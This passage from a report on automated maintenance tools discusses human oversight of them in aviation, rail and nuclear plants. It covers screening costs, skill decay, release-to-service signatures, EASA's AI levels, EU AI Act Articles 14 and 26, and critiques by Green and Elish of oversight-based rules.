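Utility D put its new screening cost at about $13 per report. That is close to the yearly fee for the software alone:

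$125,000 / 9,000 = $13.89

The figure therefore seems to exclude any time people still spend checking the software's proposals. Utility D had used the software to eliminate the screening group's meeting and expected the group to disband, so it apparently kept people in the process only until the plant could do without them.

EPRI describes no penalty for rejecting a proposed category. When Utility G introduced software to label reports for trend analysis, some staff chose to keep labelling them by hand. They could do so only until mid-2019, when the utility automated the labelling completely. A wrong label matters much less than a wrong severity rating.

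Automation may also spread beyond screening. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) adapted MIRACLE's methods to the whole maintenance process and found that planning accounted for more than 42% of the cost. If automation reached planning, planners would face the same questions about time and authority as the screeners.

### Whether anyone has tracked staff judgement

Neither the subway trial's published results nor EPRI's survey includes a measurement of how people's judgement changed over time. The subway trial was also too short to show much skill decay. EPRI's proposed performance measures concern the software, although EPRI says plants must keep some staff who can screen reports without the software.

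EPRI estimates that manual screening is 95% to 99% correct on most decisions, but it calls this figure anecdotal, and different people may put the same report in different categories. The estimate is therefore too rough to serve as a baseline for detecting skill decay.

The remaining reports are harder, which may give experienced screeners useful practice, but new screeners may struggle to learn the job if they rarely see an ordinary report. A plant could test both groups by mixing in old reports whose seriousness became clear only later, and hiding the software's proposals. At Utility D's original cost of $112 per report, 50 of these a year would cost $5,600, less than a twentieth of the software's annual fee.

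## Rules that require a person to oversee the tool

European and American law both require an authorised person to sign an airliner's release after maintenance, so no program may release one by itself. By contrast, software at one American nuclear utility files some problem reports without a person screening them. Newer rules on AI, like the aviation rules, depend on a person to oversee the tool, and they protect safety only if that person can tell when the tool is wrong.

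### What the signature covers

In Europe, Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 sets the rules on the release to service. EASA's *Proposed amendments to Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 and associated AMC and GM* (2025) would revise that regulation. A licensed engineer signs the release on behalf of the maintenance company, certifying that the company has properly done all the work ordered, using the approved instructions, and that no known fault endangers the flight. An American airline's release similarly certifies that the work followed the airline's manual, that authorised people made the required inspections, and that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly.

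These duties stay the same when a tool supplies the diagnosis. The engineer is responsible for the work and for what is known about the aircraft, but does not guarantee that the diagnosis was right. If the manual allows a passed built-in test as proof of repair, the engineer can sign off the work in good faith even though a solder joint is still cracked, as probably happened on AirAsia's A320.

Because the signed statement covers only known problems, an engineer who signs after a tool has missed a hidden crack has not made a false statement, but one who saw a warning and explained it away is in a weaker position, since the warning was known. More monitoring data could therefore expose engineers to more blame even as it makes aircraft safer.

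European rules require a way of catching errors after any critical maintenance task, meaning one where a mistake could directly endanger the flight. The usual method is an independent inspection by another qualified person. The One-Eleven's windscreen would probably count as critical under this definition, although it was not classed as a "vital point" in 1990. American airlines must likewise prevent mechanics from doing required inspections of their own work.

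Both rules require the inspector to be independent of the mechanic, but not of the tool. If both people rely on the same scan and it leaves a crack unmarked, the company can comply with the rule and still have only one real check.

Anyone injured in an accident may also have a claim against the software's developer. The new European product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It will help victims get compensation, but it does not protect the engineer's licence.

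### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels. The examples in the last column are not from EASA.

| Level | What the software does | Possible maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts sensor readings for storage |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Marks possible cracks on a scan |
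| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Rearranges the night's jobs while a planner watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Postpones inspections by itself |

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) explains that EASA also subdivides the upper levels. At level 2A the software follows a fixed division of tasks and works towards the user's goal. At 2B it can change the division as the situation develops. A person can still step in at 3A but not at 3B.

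EASA's concept paper of March 2024 includes two examples from maintenance. In one, software looks for damage in images of aircraft parts. In the other, software uses data on how each aircraft has flown, rather than fixed intervals, to decide when to inspect for corrosion. Both could belong to level 1 if a person makes the decision, but the first is easier to oversee because an inspector can look at the image and disagree with the software. A planner who approves a later corrosion inspection cannot see the metal and may not learn for years whether the software was right.

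This difference matters under EASA's approach to approving tools. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An inspector who examines every image before seeing the software's marks would provide a full check, but one who looks only at the marked images would leave the rest unverified. The corrosion program would almost always need qualification, because checking its advice means opening up the aircraft, the work it is supposed to postpone.

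EASA also recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It applies to systems that assist or cooperate with people, and covers human factors, ethics and evidence that the software works. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt these specifications to particular parts of aviation. Until then, maintenance companies have only the ordinary safety rules and EASA's guidance to go by.

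In June 2026, EASA proposed a newer version of the concept paper that adds level 3 AI and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The guidance could therefore apply to some diagnostic tools that do not use machine learning.

### The FAA and the pilots' federation

The FAA is also working from existing safety standards. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that both agencies are examining how established principles apply to software that learns from data. Certification traditionally traces each function of a program to a written requirement, which is difficult when a model has learned its behaviour from examples. Retraining is also a problem, because the model in use may no longer be the one a regulator approved.

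The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn in service. It also advises treating AI as a tool, not a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This advice rules out blaming the program, but it does not specify how the mechanic, the airline and the developer should share responsibility.

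The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, have asked for clearer limits on AI in their joint paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which also covers maintenance. The paper argues that people who remain accountable for an AI-assisted decision must have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. It says maintenance staff must be able to "audit, adjust, and challenge AI outputs". The associations consider a system unsuitable for maintenance if nobody can trace its reasoning.

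Pilots have an obvious interest in rules that keep people in charge, and the paper does not test whether those people catch the software's mistakes. ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a tool showed its user at any given time. Such a record would be useful in any case, because after an accident investigators could use it to tell whether a mechanic ignored a correct warning or followed wrong advice.

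### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
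- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles address several things that can erode judgement, including the lack of authority that made the Norfolk Southern analyst ineffective. Amendments in 2026 left both articles unchanged.

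### Which maintenance tools the Act reaches

Article 14 will apply directly to few aircraft and rail maintenance tools. Some are not AI under the Act, whose preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A typical built-in test or a hot bearing detector with a fixed limit would probably be excluded. But a tool can be AI without using machine learning. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists systems based on search and optimisation among AI technologies. A scheduler like the one in Hong Kong could therefore count as AI if a European railway used it.

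An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as an aircraft or a train. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce danger and components whose failure would cause it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function. A machine-learning program that monitors a helicopter's gearbox would probably qualify.

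Yet Article 14 would still not apply to it directly, because the Act places aircraft and trains in a special group of products to which only a few of its articles apply. The Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EASA's proposal is part of this process. Taking the requirements into account is weaker than applying them, but rules written for aviation can suit maintenance work better than a general law.

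The Act has another list of high-risk uses, which includes software that manages workers. A tool falls into this category if it makes decisions on the terms of employment, allocates tasks by "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or monitors and evaluates workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where the limits are. Applied to maintenance tools that count as AI, they lead to roughly these answers:

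| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that uses availability and licences | Probably not | These are neutral facts about who can do the job |
| Scheduler that gives key jobs to the mechanics with the best ratings | Yes | It allocates tasks by past performance |
| Scheduler that uses punctuality and refused shifts as signs of morale | Yes | Both describe individual behaviour |
| Program that sets working hours and rest periods | Probably | These can be terms of employment |
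| Fatigue monitor used only for safety | Probably not | The draft excludes purely medical or safety uses |
| Fatigue monitor that also feeds performance reviews | Yes | It evaluates workers |

A scheduler that avoids giving critical jobs to tired mechanics is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it allocates work based on a fact about the individual mechanic. The draft does not cover this combination.

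The category exists to protect workers from unfair treatment, not aircraft from bad maintenance. A scheduling tool that uses only availability and licences can therefore fall outside Article 14, even though it leaves out nearly everything a good supervisor would want to know. Adding data on how each mechanic behaves could bring the tool under Article 14.

An employer can't avoid the category just by adding a human approval step, such as a weekly meeting to vet a finished schedule. The European Commission treats a decision as made by the system if a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the system's output.

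The employment rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so an airline could run an old scheduler for years without meeting Article 14. The guidelines may also change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them, and that even the final version will not bind the courts.

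### Whether overseers can do what the rules expect

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. He argued that people often cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. Green wants institutions to justify using the tool at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on it.

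He wrote about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices. A mechanic can often check a tool against a physical object, but a judge cannot check a prediction about a defendant that way. The life-support experiment still supports his main point, because most students who had only heard a warning about the aid missed its first failure to raise an alarm. A company could give its overseers the same warning and claim that this made them aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires.

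The article calls for effective oversight, which gives regulators grounds to ask for more, but it sets no minimum for how many of the tool's errors people must catch. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Companies must still take steps to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A regulator could turn Green's demand into a number. Suppose a tool misses 5 of every 100 cracks, and inspectors overlook 58% of the missed ones, as Bertović's trainees did with the defects their aid left out:

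5 × 0.58 = 2.9 cracks

If the regulator accepts at most one undetected crack in 100, inspectors can overlook no more than one in five of the cracks that the tool misses. The company could plant defects to test whether its inspectors meet that limit before counting them as a safeguard. EASA's question about whether the human role is realistic supports such a test, but does not yet require companies to run one.

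### Who takes the blame

Rules that rely on an overseer also affect who is blamed after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined that term for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, though that person had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

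A release to service could easily lead to one engineer being blamed for a tool's mistake, because it leaves that engineer's name on the last document before the flight. British Airways treated the One-Eleven accident as one man's lapse, and his signature would still have been on the form if a tool had recommended the wrong bolts.

European law offers the engineer some protection. The engineer signs for the company, which remains responsible for its staff, tools and procedures. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 generally stops employers from punishing aviation staff for mistakes revealed by safety reports. It makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for severe disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not rule out criminal prosecution. A company might still use Article 14 of the EU AI Act to argue that an overseer who knew about automation bias and could override the system should have done so.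 That argument would be fair only if the overseer had the time and the evidence to spot the mistake.

### The power to refuse

A good reply to both Green and Elish is that a named person who must sign can also refuse, which keeps the aircraft on the ground even if the airline's managers object. Removing the signature requirement because people are poor at supervising software would also remove this power, and a mechanic who saw a problem could only complain.

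The legal texts support this reply for aircraft. An engineer can veto a particular flight by withholding the release, whereas Article 14 lets an overseer reject a particular output. The overseer of a scheduling tool could reject tonight's plan but might still have to produce another with the same tired crew. Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority but doesn't specify whether that includes cancelling the work.

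A veto works best against dangers a person can see. An engineer can refuse to sign when a part is missing, when the shift has skipped an inspection or when a mechanic is falling asleep. Green's objection is strongest where the tool's mistake leaves no visible sign, such as a crack the software did not mark or a corrosion inspection it postponed. In those cases, the engineer's signature adds little unless someone has also tested the tool or looked at the part without its help.
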